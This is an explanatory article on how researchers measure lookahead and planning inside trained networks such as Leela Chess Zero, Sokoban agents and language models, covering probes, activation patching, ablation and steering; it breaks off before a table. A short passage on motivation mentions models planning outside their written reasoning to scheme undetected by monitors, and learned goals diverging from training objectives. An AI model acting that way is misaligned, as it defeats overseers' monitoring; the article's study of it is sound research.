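# Measuring how far ahead trained neural networks look, and what that says about their goals

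## What it means for a network to look ahead

Neural networks produce their outputs one at a time. A chess network picks a move, and a language model picks the next piece of a word. A network uses lookahead when it makes such a choice using internal information about states, actions or outputs that come later. Over the past few years, researchers have reported lookahead in networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They have also reported it in language models, though those findings are more disputed. They look for it by reading and altering the numbers inside a network while it runs. The findings are evidence about how capable these systems are, and some people in AI safety hope they are also evidence about what goals the systems pursue.

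### One move, two networks

In one puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Chess players call such a line of best moves for both sides the principal variation.

Two networks could both play the knight move for different reasons. The pattern network learned from millions of games, in many of which a knight sacrifice near the enemy king won when a rook was ready to join the attack. It gives the sacrifice a high score because this board resembles those, and nothing inside it represents a rook on h4. The lookahead network computes, somewhere between board and output, that a rook can move to h4 once the pawn has captured and that this ends the game. Its preference for the knight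 move depends on that result.

Changing the board helps a little in telling the two networks apart. If a pawn is added on f4, between the rook and h4, the mate disappears. The lookahead network should then stop playing the sacrifice, while the pattern network may still play it. But a network that has learned more patterns might have one for blocked rooks too, so researchers can't fully distinguish the two from their moves alone and have to examine what the network computes before it chooses a move.

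The lookahead network holds a *plan*, a represented sequence of future actions, and it need not hold more than one. *Search* means generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and choosing one. The network would be searching if it also followed up a quiet queen move, assessed where it led and preferred the sacrifice because of the comparison. Jenner and colleagues tested for lookahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines.

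*Lookahead depth* is how many steps ahead the information reaches, and the figure means little without its unit. Jenner and colleagues count one turn by one player as a move (chess programmers say half-move or ply), so the rook move is the third in the line, two moves after the knight move. A chess player who counts White's turn and Black's reply together would call the same puzzle a mate in two. In Sokoban the unit is a step in the environment, and in a language model it is a token. The measured depth also depends on the test, since a method that only decodes a future move from a network may find a greater depth than one that shows the move affects the network's choice.

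*Goal horizon* is how far into the future a system's behaviour is organised to bring about outcomes. It needs a separate name from lookahead depth because the two can differ. On this board, the pattern network has a lookahead depth of zero moves, yet its play works towards a win two moves later. A short-horizon, or myopic, goal gives no weight to outcomes after some stated time.

### What happens in one run

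A neural network is a long calculation, done in layers, that uses numbers called parameters, which are set by training. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, sums the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so if a chess network represents a rook on h4, it does so in its activations.

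Most language models are transformers, a design that splits the input into positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied, from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, is also a transformer, but its positions are the 64 squares of the board. Each position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which in this network contains 768 numbers. Each of the 15 layers computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them (Leela's layers also rescale the result). Within a layer, attention carries information between positions, and another part works on each position separately. So if one layer adds information about a rook to the vector for h4, a later layer can carry it to g6, where it can affect the score of the knight move.

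A language model's forward pass outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, and attention can still use what the network computed at earlier tokens. Leela's network, as Jenner and colleagues ran it, processes each board separately and keeps nothing from the previous turn. If it plays the rook to h4 after Black captures on g6, it has had to find that move again from the new position.

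### The network and the engine around it

Chess engines have always looked ahead in a way that anyone can check by reading their code. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the engine Leela does it. Leela's neural network has a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which predicts the outcome of the game. Programmers wrote a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search that uses both. It starts from the current board, tries moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and returns most often to moves that the policy head favoured or that led to good predicted outcomes. The engine then plays the move with the most visits.

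Without the search, only the policy network remains, which takes in one board and outputs one set of move probabilities. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows, with and without search. The full version runs 400 simulations before each move, while the policy-only version examines only the current position.

Policy networks play chess very well without search. The one Jenner and colleagues examined reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. This makes internal lookahead plausible but doesn't prove it. Leela's policy head is trained to reproduce the share of visits that tree search gave to each move, so its training target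 already contains the results of looking ahead. A network might match that target by computing future moves itself, or by learning which kinds of position lead the search to favor which kinds of move.

### Three criteria for planning

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the usual definition of planning requires an explicit world model, a component that predicts what an action will do. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model, and its successor MuZero learns one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network with neither an explicit world model nor a handwritten search could plan. They studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that runs several internal rounds of computation before each action. It plays Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto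 targets but can never pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the world model from the definition. The agent must still form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Evaluation is the hardest of these to observe, so the researchers look for indirect signs of it, such as the agent representing a route that proves infeasible and then replacing it with a longer one.

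Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design and left evaluation out. On their definition a network *causally represents* a plan if two conditions hold. Write $z_t$ for the network's activations now, $s_k$ for a situation that might arise later, and $a_k$ for the action the network would take there. The prediction condition requires a simple model $m$ (a probe, in the usual term) that can read the future action from the present activations, so that on average

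$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t.$$

The causality condition requires that if an experimenter edits $z_t$ so that the probe decodes a different action, the network then takes that action.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search separately, as producing more than one plan, whole or partial, estimating how each would turn out, and picking the one rated best. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network has plans but does not search, whereas Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to search in theirs. Part of this disagreement is over what should count as search. Bush and colleagues take the revision of a bad plan as a sign of evaluation, while Taufeeque and colleagues want to see competing plans and a mechanism that decides between them.

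Language models pose a further problem, because a future word can be predictable without any planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from the model's activations, though the task needs no planning. They instead require the model's representation of a future word to have two causal effects. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to write that word later than the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write a context into which the word fits.

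Hanna and Ameisen separate their two conditions with a sentence that also separates the three criteria. Suppose a language model has read "The capital of Texas" and will continue with "is Austin". Suppose also that a probe can read "Austin" from the activations at "Texas", and that editing this representation changes which city the model goes on to name. For contrast, take a model that has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and will continue with "an accountant", where a represented "accountant" leads it to write "an" instead of "a". If each written word counts as an action, the verdicts differ:

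| Criterion | "is Austin" | "an accountant" |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: form plans, evaluate them, act on them | Not shown to plan: no sign of evaluation | Not shown to plan: no sign that the model assessed "accountant" against, say, "bookkeeper" |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: a plan that is predictable and causal | Causally represented plan | Causally represented plan, if edits change the noun as the probe predicts |
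| Hanna and Ameisen: forward and backward planning | Not planning: the model would write "is" whatever the capital | Planning, if the representation also causes the noun |

Other groups define planning differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) count any earlier representation that encodes properties of the later word, such as its rhyme, as forward planning, and require a causal effect only for planning to count as successful. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, under which suppressing the representation must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the target word altogether. The two groups also disagree about whether small models plan their rhymes, and their different definitions may explain part of that disagreement.

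The chess lookahead network doesn't fit these criteria neatly. The rook move it represents cannot directly cause the later rook move, because the network starts afresh on the next board, so the causality and forward-planning conditions, taken literally, both fail. But the represented rook move does influence the choice of the knight move, and lookahead requires only that influence on the present output. This makes it closest to backward planning. The "accountant" case also counts as lookahead, because the coming noun affects the article. The "Austin" case does not, because the model doesn't use its information about a later word when choosing "is".

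### Why people want a depth figure

Jenner and colleagues ask whether networks learn algorithms such as lookahead or rely on large collections of heuristics, and they expect the answer to help predict future capabilities. A network that works out the consequences of moves might handle a board unlike any in its training, where learned patterns would fail. Measuring its lookahead depth would then indicate how far ahead it can work out those consequences.

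Unspoken planning is a more direct safety concern. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model could use planning that never appears in this text to scheme undetected. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) investigates representations of future outputs that shape a model's writing but that no behavioural test would reveal. Measuring how far ahead a model looks would give some idea of how much it can prepare without writing it down.

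The most ambitious use of lookahead measurements is to judge how far ahead a system's goals reach. Taufeeque and colleagues connect the study of planning with mesa-optimisers, AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the training objective. A network that represents only the next few steps may still have goals that extend beyond them, because lookahead depth describes the information that goes into a choice, while goal horizon concerns the outcomes that the behaviour serves. Short lookahead would imply short-term goals only if a network could serve only the outcomes it represents. The pattern network is a counterexample, since it never represents the checkmate that its sacrifice prepares.

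## How probes and interventions find a represented future

Researchers train probes on a network's activations to find out whether it represents the future. To test whether the network uses what it represents, they change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Training a probe

To test whether a trained Sokoban network represents the direction it will move five steps from now, researchers can let it play many levels and save its activations at every step. After each level, they label each step's activations with the move the network made five steps later. They then fit a probe to predict these labels from the activations, without changing the network's own parameters.

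Most probes are linear, meaning that they only weigh the activations and add them up. For each possible outcome $c$, such as "left", a linear probe computes a score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h_t + b_c,$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of activations at step $t$, $w_c$ is a vector of weights of the same length, and $b_c$ is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and sums the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

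$$P(y_{t+k} = c \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $y_{t+k}$ is what happens $k$ steps later, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes $j$. Training adjusts the weights and constants to give the correct labels high probabilities. Each value of $k$ needs its own labels and probe, and a plot of the probes' scores against $k$ shows how far ahead the probes can predict the outcome.

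Researchers keep probes simple because the activations often contain the whole present situation. A large enough probe could learn to work out the future from that, so its success would be no evidence that the network itself represents the future. The chess probe that Jenner and colleagues used is slightly more complex than a linear one because it combines the vectors of two squares.

Researchers then test the probe on cases held out from its training. Jenner and colleagues trained on 70% of their puzzles and tested on the other 30%. In a game with many steps per level, holding out whole levels is safer, because neighbouring steps have similar activations and nearly the same future. If steps from the same level were in both sets, a probe could do well just by identifying the level.

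The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the probe gets right, but it can flatter a probe when one outcome dominates. Say that boxes will leave 10 of the 100 squares on a Sokoban board. A probe that always answers "no box will leave" has an accuracy of 90% and has found nothing. F1 corrects for this by combining precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds):

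$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The lazy probe has an F1 of 0. A probe that picks out eight squares and is right about six of them has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.67, though its accuracy is 94%, only four points higher than the lazy probe's. When there are several outcomes, such as the four directions, Taufeeque and colleagues compute a separate F1 for each outcome against all the others.

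### What a probe's score has to beat

Even a good score on held-out cases means little without a comparison, such as the score on a network of the same design with random parameters. Jenner and colleagues' probe of the chess network Leela correctly identified the destination square of the move two turns ahead in 92% of test puzzles. On a randomly initialised copy of Leela, the same kind of probe was right in 15%. This rules out that the probe was computing the move by itself, and shows that training made the future move much easier to read from the network.

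Researchers can also train the probe on the raw input, such as the board or the tokens, instead of the activations. If it does just as well, it can predict the future without anything the network computed. If it does better on the activations, the network may still represent only the present. For example, a chess network might compute that a king is exposed, which is a fact about the current board, and the probe could use that to predict a coming check.

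A third baseline measures how much a probe can simply memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with probes that read parts of speech from an older language model called ELMo. For comparison they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

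| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Anyone who uses probes to find the layer where a future move appears could run into the same problem.

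*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the control a rather trivial exercise in memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap gave it the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but the researchers' other tests pointed the opposite way. They concluded that a representation can still help a probe learn random labels. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as the standard check on a probe's accuracy.

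For lookahead, a control has to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use, which may well be position. A full stop is more likely late in a sentence than early, so a probe that detects only how far into the sentence it is can predict something about the next few tokens. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could use a similar shortcut. They predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. A probe that relies only on position does equally well on the true and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5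 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### A readable future that nobody planned

Hanna and Ameisen's model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on shows why these comparisons matter. When the model has just written 6, its activations must encode 6 in some form for it to write 8 next. A probe can then predict the number four places later just by learning that 6 goes with 14 and 8 with 16.

Here all three baselines would show that the probe's accuracy is misleading. A probe that reads the token "6" directly would do just as well. So would a probe on a random network, because even a random network gives each number its own vector. A probe could also learn a random label for each number as easily as the true one.

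In other cases, the probe beats the baselines. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. They then replaced the last-token activations at every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. If the choice of animal depended on the information the probe detected, the model should now have written about the other animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and most of the time the animal stayed the same.

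This shows that a probe can read a future word from a position on which that word hardly depends. It doesn't show that the model chose its animal at the last moment, because the model could still attend to the rest of the story's opening sentence and may have based the choice on several positions at once.

### Overwriting part of a run

The animal experiment used activation patching. In the chess version, the clean board is the puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6 so that the rook can mate on h4. The corrupted board adds a pawn on f4, which blocks the rook. The researchers run the network on the corrupted board and save its activations. They then run it on the clean board, but after layer 10, for example, they replace the vector for h4 with the saved one and let the remaining layers run normally. They compare the final probability of the knight sacrifice with its probability in a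 run without the replacement. Repeating this for every square and layer maps where the relevant information is at each stage.

The square h4 is empty on both boards, so its vector can differ only because earlier layers have carried the pawn's effect to that square. If patching h4 makes the network stop choosing the sacrifice, the choice depended on information stored there. That information could be "the rook will go here", but it could also be "the rook attacks this square", which is already true. Patching shows where information matters and a probe can help identify what it is, so the case for lookahead is stronger when a probe finds the future move in the same place where patching changes the network's choice.

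The size of an effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Jenner and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct move, which for a probability $p$ are

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, so if patching reduces the log-odds by 2, the new probability is $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 12%. The same reduction takes 90% down to 55%, but 99% only to 93%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why this kind of measure suits transformers. Each component of the network adds to the scores used to compute the probabilities, and adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. They prefer to measure the difference between two answers' scores, which behaves in much the same way.

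These measures can exaggerate an intervention's effect when the starting probability is tiny, so it makes sense to report the plain probabilities as well. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to steer small language models towards chosen rhyme words. In one test, the intervention made the target word 33,860 times as likely, a rise of about 10 in log-odds, but the word's probability was still below 1%.

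Patching can be done in two directions. Jenner and colleagues put corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the network needed the clean ones. Researchers can also put clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether those are enough to bring the original answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. Suppose a network stores the coming rook move on both d4 and h4 and can use either copy. Corrupting one square doesn't change the answer, because the other copy is intact, so a researcher who corrupts one square at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Restoring one square in a corrupted run would show that it does. If the network instead needs information from both squares together, restoring only one won't bring the answer back, and the restoring test will miss that both matter.

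This kind of redundancy occurs in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads (units that each do part of a layer's attention) that are idle until another head is disrupted and then take over its work. In one study, such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head could look less than a third as important as it was. When a test on single components finds nothing, researchers can patch in both directions and patch groups of squares or tokens at once. Without those checks, a measured lookahead depth of zero may mean only that the information was in several places.

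### Choosing the corrupted input

A patching test can only detect information that differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Changing "Mary" to "Alice" reveals where the model stores the names. Changing the second "John" to a new name, so that no name occurs twice, reveals the parts of the model that detect the repetition. Neither change would reveal the parts that recognise English, because both versions are in English. A test for lookahead therefore needs two inputs that lead to different futures and differ in as little else as possible.

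For chess, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million, to automate the choice of altered board. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept an alteration only if it cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also discarded boards where the position had become much better for the player, because Leela often rejected the old move there only because a better one had become available, such as capturing a free queen. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least.

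The idea is that both networks would detect a shallow pattern, so a change that only Leela responds to should involve something deeper. This filter removes many uninteresting explanations, but it selects whatever Leela can do and the weak network can't, which could include very subtle pattern recognition as well as lookahead. It could also exclude any simple lookahead that the weak network shares.

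With language, patching requires two texts with the same number of tokens, because it copies the activations at one position into the same position of another run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with damaged text, could therefore use patching only for replaced or misspelled words, since dropping or inserting a word shifts everything after it. An older method avoids the search for a matching text by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares this with swapping in another real word, which produces an ordinary sentence of the kind the model was trained on, whereas noise produces an input that no text could. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the results depend on the noise level, and that at a slightly lower level the model may still recover the right answer.

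### Ablation and steering

Researchers can ablate a component without a second input by setting its activations to zero and seeing what the network gets wrong. Zero isn't a natural baseline for most components, so many researchers replace the activations with their average over a dataset instead. Both methods remove everything the component carried, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the future. If ablating the vector for h4 makes a chess network choose a bad move, the ablation may have removed information about the rook's coming move, or only the fact that h4 is empty.

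Narrower ablations and random controls make the evidence stronger. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features, the units of an auxiliary model that rewrites a network's activations in more interpretable pieces. In the test where a coming "accountant" calls for "an", they set the features for the planned word to zero, and in a separate test they multiplied them by five. They then did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token. Removing random features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them never improved results the way boosting the planned word's features did. The boosting result is more convincing because it is easy to cause damage by accident.

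Steering tries to write a particular future into the network. Taufeeque and colleagues do this with the smallest change that will make a probe read what they want. If $h$ is the present activation vector and $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired outcome, such as a box moving up, the new vector is

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\; a - h\cdot p)}{p\cdot p}.$$

The product $h\cdot p$ is the probe's present score for that outcome, leaving out its constant, and $a$ is the score the researchers want. The difference $a - h\cdot p$ is the shortfall. The "max" sets the shortfall to zero if the score is already high enough, which leaves $h$ unchanged. Only movement along $p$ affects the score, so the rule moves $h$ only in that direction. Dividing by $p\cdot p$, the squared length of $p$, makes the step just long enough to reach $a$. With $h=(1,0)$, $p=(1,2)$ and $a=11$, the present score is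 1, the shortfall is 10 and $p\cdot p$ is 5. The rule therefore adds $2p$, giving $h'=(3,4)$, which has a score of $3+8=11$.

Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. Bush and colleagues had only added $p$ to the activations, which worked on small handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed the more exact rule to see any effect on hard levels.

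Taufeeque and colleagues then counted how often the agent acted as the edited representation predicted. One probe read the direction in which the agent would next leave each square, with an F1 of 72.3%, but steering with that probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended only 7.1% of the time. This repeats the animal result in a different kind of network, and the same caution applies. They edited one square at a time while the rest of the network still held the old plan, and they suspect that this contradiction made the network malfunction in some of their tests. A low figure could mean that the network doesn't use the information, or that the edit was too small to override everything else.

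### Leverage and range

Patching some parts of a network changes the output a lot whatever those parts represent. Leela computes the score of a move from two vectors in its last layer, those of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Patching g6 in the final layers is therefore bound to change the score of a knight move to g6, even if the network doesn't look ahead. Jenner and colleagues expected this large effect and did not count it as evidence. Their argument depends on a square whose vector isn't used directly to score the first move.

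In a language model, the corresponding place is the last token before the output. Jacopin found that even randomly chosen features had their greatest effect there, though it was far weaker than that of his rhyme features. So a sharp peak at one position isn't enough to show that the model represents a plan there. Researchers can compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size at the same position, and give more weight to effects at positions further from the output. Jacopin also checked his code by patching a prompt with its own activations and by patching at a position where the two prompts had identical activations. Neither should change anything, but an earlier version of his code failed the second check, which exposed a bug.

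The other danger is that an intervention, most obviously steering, can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the target score $a$ too high, their agent began to move at random, and when they set it too low, steering had no effect. The best value ranged from 10 to 40 across their probes. A sensible precaution is to try a range of strengths and check that the network still behaves competently at the one that works.

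Patching disturbs the network less, because the new activations come from a real run, but the mixture of two runs can still be unnatural. In the chess example, the vector for h4 would carry the effects of a pawn on f4 while the vector for f4 represented an empty square. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures from the normal range across a wide variety of intervention methods. Some are harmless, because the later layers ignore the difference. Others, which the paper calls pernicious, activate a mechanism that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of how the network normally works.

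Tools for catching this are beginning to appear. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, measures how far a patched activation $x$ lies from the usual ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary together. By default the library flags anything with $D$ above 2, and it calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. Neither threshold should be taken over blindly for lookahead tests. For a single number, 2 is a reasonable limit, but for a vector of 768 numbers, the size of Leela's, a perfectly normal activation has a $D$ of around 28. The rule about effect size is also awkward, because a genuine plan should have a large effect too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*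 (2026) takes up the problem of checking the detectors themselves, using interventions for which the researchers already know whether the effect is genuine.

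## Chess: the coming moves inside Leela's network

Three studies have applied these methods to the same chess network. Jenner and colleagues found that it represents the move the player will make two turns from now and relies on it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves and alternative lines of play. Sandmann and colleagues then found thousands of positions where the lookahead seems to work but the network still plays the wrong move.

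### The network and its training

Leela's developers call this network T82-768x15x24h, after its 768 numbers per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million. The input encodes which piece stands on each square and whether it belongs to the player or the opponent. The input for each square also includes 64 fixed numbers marking which other squares some chess piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch. Attention runs in both directions between any two squares, whereas in most language models a token can only draw on earlier ones.

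At the output, the policy head turns each square's final vector into two new vectors, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. The score of a move from square $a$ to square $b$ is the product of the matching pair:

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = s_a \cdot t_b.$$

The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities with a softmax. The value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

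The visit shares that the policy head learned to reproduce came from tree searches by an earlier Leela network. If $N(m)$ is the number of visits to move $m$, its share is $\pi(m) = N(m)/\sum_j N(j)$, and training reduces the loss

$$-\sum_m \pi(m)\,\ln p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the network's own probability. The loss is smallest when the two match. It concerns only the present move, and no label ever tells the network what the player should do two turns later. If the network represents later moves, it presumably does so because that helped it predict the outcome of the search.

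The original network takes the current board and the seven before it as input. This makes patching awkward, because anyone who adds a pawn to the current board would also have to invent matching earlier boards. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the earlier boards, and checked that it played as well as before.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

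Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where Leela was especially likely to need lookahead, because general principles are enough to play many chess positions well. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which come from real games. Each puzzle has one winning move and a recorded principal variation of at least three moves.

They dropped a puzzle if the much weaker network gave more than 10% to any move the player has to find, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also dropped it if the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply. This last condition keeps lines in which the reply is more or less forced, since otherwise there would be no definite third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles survived, one in forty. (Cruz and Sandmann and colleagues, who built on the published code, give the two thresholds for the weak network as 5% and 70%.)

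The filter changed the mix of puzzles as well as their difficulty. In 83% of the puzzles that passed it, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. This happens in 47% of the full collection.

### Patching the square of the third move

In the patching experiment, the researchers overwrote the activations of one square in one layer at a time with those from the altered board. In early layers, overwriting the square where the two boards differ had the largest effect, because little of the difference had spread yet. In late layers, the largest effect came from overwriting the destination of the first move, which feeds directly into the score. In between, after layer 10, overwriting the destination of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability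 of 50% to 13%.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two destinations. These maxima averaged 0.55, and the effect at the third move's square was more than three times as large. The comparison is demanding because the largest of 61 effects will often be large by chance.

The square of the opponent's reply did not stand out, and neither did the squares that pieces leave. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter much, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not make the first move look any worse. For example, if the network missed that Black can capture the knight on g6, moving a knight there would look no worse.

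### The head that carries information back

The researchers patched the 360 attention heads one by one to find how information about the third move reaches the first move's square. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

An attention head computes a weight for every pair of squares, $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ weights in total, and each weight controls how much information one square takes from another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was for information moving from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time", although it happens within a single forward pass on a single board.

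They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights in that head instead had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights per board, so it is surprising that one of them matters this much. Still, in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, and the researchers expect that other heads serve a similar function.

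A second experiment concerns what happens after the third move. Some of Leela's attention heads have patterns that look like the legal moves of one type of piece. By inspecting random examples, the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the network might use its rook heads to work out what a rook could do from there. To test this, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's destination square, except back to the square the piece came from. They made this exception so that the block would leave the move itself intact and remove only its consequences.

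In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, made little difference. The test used only puzzles whose main line continues after the third move, so that consequences remained to analyse.

This is perhaps the hardest of the results to explain without lookahead. The current position alone could explain why h4 matters, for example because the rook already attacks it. But the network also depends on information leaving h4 along the lines on which a rook would move, even though there is usually no rook there before the third move. The experiment shows that the effect depends on which piece will arrive, but it doesn't isolate a lookahead mechanism because, as the researchers say, the heads probably have simpler jobs too.

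### Reading the third move with a bilinear probe

L12H12 also suggested how to build a probe. An attention head compares two squares by multiplying their vectors through learned matrices, and the probe does the same. Given the destination $t_1$ of the first move, which anyone can read from Leela's output, it estimates the probability that square $y$ is the destination $t_3$ of the third:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left( (h_y^L)^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1}^L + c \right).$$

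Here $h_y^L$ is the vector of square $y$ after layer $L$, and $c$ is a learned constant. The matrices $U$ and $V$ each compress a vector of 768 numbers to 32, and the probe multiplies the two short vectors to score each of the 64 squares. It is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors separately. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, uses the predicted destination to predict the square the piece will come from.

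The first probe was 92% accurate on the activations after layer 12, compared with 15% on a random network. The researchers trained each probe five times, and the uncertainty is about one percentage point for the first figure and two for the second.

The probe can score 92% only because of how the puzzles were selected. Each has one forced line, and Leela finds every move in it when given the position where that move is due. In an ordinary position, the third move depends on a reply that nobody can foresee, so no probe could do as well. The score also doesn't show how the network arrived at the square. It could have followed the line, or it could have learned that similar sacrifices are usually followed by a move to that square. Together, the score and the ablations establish that the network locates the coming move and uses that location to choose the present one.

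### One puzzle through the layers

Sandmann and colleagues followed several puzzles through the network, including the knight sacrifice on g6. Their method shows which move Leela would play if its computation stopped at a given layer. They zero out everything later layers would add, keep those layers' rescaling, and pass the result to the policy head. Others had already developed the idea for language models, calling it the *logit lens*.

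A readout like this could easily be meaningless, since the policy head was trained to read only the last layer. To check, the researchers had the readouts from different layers, numbered 0 to 14, play chess against one another. On the Elo scale, where a higher rating means a stronger player, the readout after layer 0 rated 609, after layer 9 1055, and after layer 13 1670, while the complete network rated 2268. Strength rose at every step, so the intermediate readouts seem to reflect something about the network's progress.

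For the knight puzzle, the probabilities of five moves developed as follows:

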